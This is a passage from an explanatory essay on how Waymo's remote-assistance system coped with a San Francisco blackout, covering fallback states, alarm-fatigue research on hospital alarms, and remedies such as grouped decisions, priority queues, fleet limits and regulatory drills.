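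Smith focuses on the fallback state. On the industry's standard scale, a "level 4" vehicle can reach a safe condition without human help, while a "level 3" vehicle may need a person to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably only level 3. He wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe condition. With a better fallback state, many cars would have waited at the kerb for the same slow answers instead of blocking intersections.

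Philip Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. That would have been at about 5 p.m., 55 minutes earlier than it did. Waymo could have acted even earlier by responding to the outage itself. Its cars had been detecting dark signals for five hours before the surge, so it could have stopped accepting new rides in the blackout area at 3 p.m., when it was already recalling some cars.

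Waymo had reasons to wait, since the cars were coping, the city's trains were also disrupted, and it wanted passengers to complete their trips. But it could have let those trips finish while refusing new ones. Its most serious failure seems to be that it didn't make a fleet-wide decision early, because such a decision would have limited the harm even with the existing threshold, staff and fallback state. This was also the only measure that required no design work or hiring beforehand.

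### The software change

Waymo responded by changing its software and procedures. By the end of January 2026, a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals would alert staff, who could mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region have more information and send fewer requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Jain told the hearing these cars "don't even need to reach out" to an agent about dark signals.

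One decision by people who can see the whole outage replaces thousands of small confirmations. It is also a temporary form of retuning, because it raises the escalation threshold for every car in the region. But the decision may not suit every intersection. During the December outage, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that expects an ordinary four-way stop has to recognise the officer. Cars should still ask about anything the blackout does not explain.

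The new setting covers only one common cause. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), but one car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, attributes several traffic jams to the cars. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. Before the next storm, it stopped all Bay Area rides from 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), this time acting before any car was in trouble.

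### Alarm fatigue

Even senior staff with time to spare may respond badly if nearly every case they receive is a false alarm. They come to expect that the next one will be false too, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Hospital staff with alarm fatigue hear so many alarms that they respond late or not at all.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a task to do while alarms sounded. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten volunteers responded to a share of alarms close to the share that were true. Someone who responds to a quarter of alarms and cannot tell which are true misses three quarters of the real emergencies. Senior staff should do better, because they can usually look at the case before deciding.

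Hospital monitors produce many false alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded 187 audible alarms per bed per day in five intensive care units, or about one every eight minutes. They checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and found that 88.8% were false.

False alarms may also slow people down. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward needed no action. The more needless alarms a patient had set off in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next. Fatigue is one explanation, but nurses with many alarms may have been busier.

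In a later video study by Bonafide's team (2017), the typical response took about 10 minutes, but nurses responded to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms in about one minute. The nurses were evidently still listening and had learned which alarms mattered. This works well as long as the alarms are labeled correctly.

Repeated alerts seem to be especially harmful. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made the clinicians about 30% less likely to accept one, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But they did not become less responsive to newly introduced alerts over time, so removing uninformative alerts may help more than rotating staff.

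All this evidence concerns alarms from machines. Senior staff may stay more attentive to referrals from operators who explain the problem, but this needs checking.

Even a moderate loss of attention can change which trigger is best. In the previous section, the sensitive trigger escalated about 509 cases a day, including 9 of the 10 faults, and the selective one escalated about 57, including 7 of the faults. If seniors correct 80% of the faults they see, they correct 7.2 a day with the sensitive trigger and 5.6 with the selective one. But if the extra false alarms lower their success rate with the sensitive trigger below about 62%, they correct fewer faults than they would with the selective one, while reviewing about nine times as many cases.

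### Remedies and their costs

Surge staffing is the most obvious remedy and one of the most expensive. Ten seniors could clear the burst of 60 cases in half an hour instead of five hours. But if those were the only cases in a ten-hour shift, the seniors would be busy 5% of the time. It is cheaper to train people who normally do other work and call them in when needed, much as an air traffic supervisor calls controllers back from a break, but they must arrive before the delays cause harm. Waymo has incident managers on duty at all hours and can call on more than 100 specialists. These staff can coordinate a response, but Waymo has not said how many of them can answer cars' requests.

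Grouping similar requests needs far fewer people. If a senior spends 15 minutes confirming that all 60 cases have the same cause and then settles them together, the last case waits 15 minutes instead of nearly five hours. But mistakes are no longer independent. A senior who is wrong 2% of the time makes an average of 1.2 errors in 60 separate decisions. One grouped decision has the same average, but a 2% chance of getting all 60 wrong. The senior should therefore release a few cases first and check the results, as developers do with a staged software release.

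A priority queue protects urgent cases without adding staff. Suppose one of the 11 cases that arrive each hour is urgent, and the senior takes urgent cases next, after finishing the current case. Urgent cases then wait 5 minutes on average instead of 55, while the others wait 60. This works very well if someone can tell which cases are urgent. A dangerous case mislabeled as routine waits even longer than before, and if operators mark everything urgent, the benefit disappears. SFCTA reports that Waymo has created such a system for operational problems. For robotaxis, a car that blocks an ambulance should come first, followed by cars whose removal would free several others.

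Companies can also limit the fleet to what their staff can support. A team that can answer 600 requests an hour can handle at most 1,200 cars if each sends one request every two hours. If a blackout raises this to six requests an hour per car, the limit falls to 100 cars, and the company should stay well below it to avoid long queues. A smaller fleet provides fewer rides, often when people need them most. Withdrawing cars is slow because they must drive through intersections where the traffic lights are out to reach a depot. The company therefore has to start before the queue forms.

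Regulators could require companies to prove that they can manage a surge. Koopman and Cummings both want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. In May 2026 the CPUC asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, and in August it approved the company's expansion into more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the San Francisco blackout, but CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the protest as outside the scope of the review. Staff found Waymo's answer responsive and its safety plan complete. A drill with hundreds of simulated requests would be stronger evidence, though it would take some staff time and perhaps reduce service for a few hours.

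Safer fallback states are the only one of these remedies that would work if the cars could not reach anyone, which Smith points out could happen if a power cut also brought down wireless networks. A car could be programmed to pull over if it has had no answer after, say, 30 seconds, and to avoid entering an intersection until it has room to leave. These changes would take engineering work and make some trips slower. The cars would also need somewhere to park, and hundreds of them may not find space on crowded streets. Waymo could agree on stopping places with the city in advance and keep enough of them free for the cars it has on the road.
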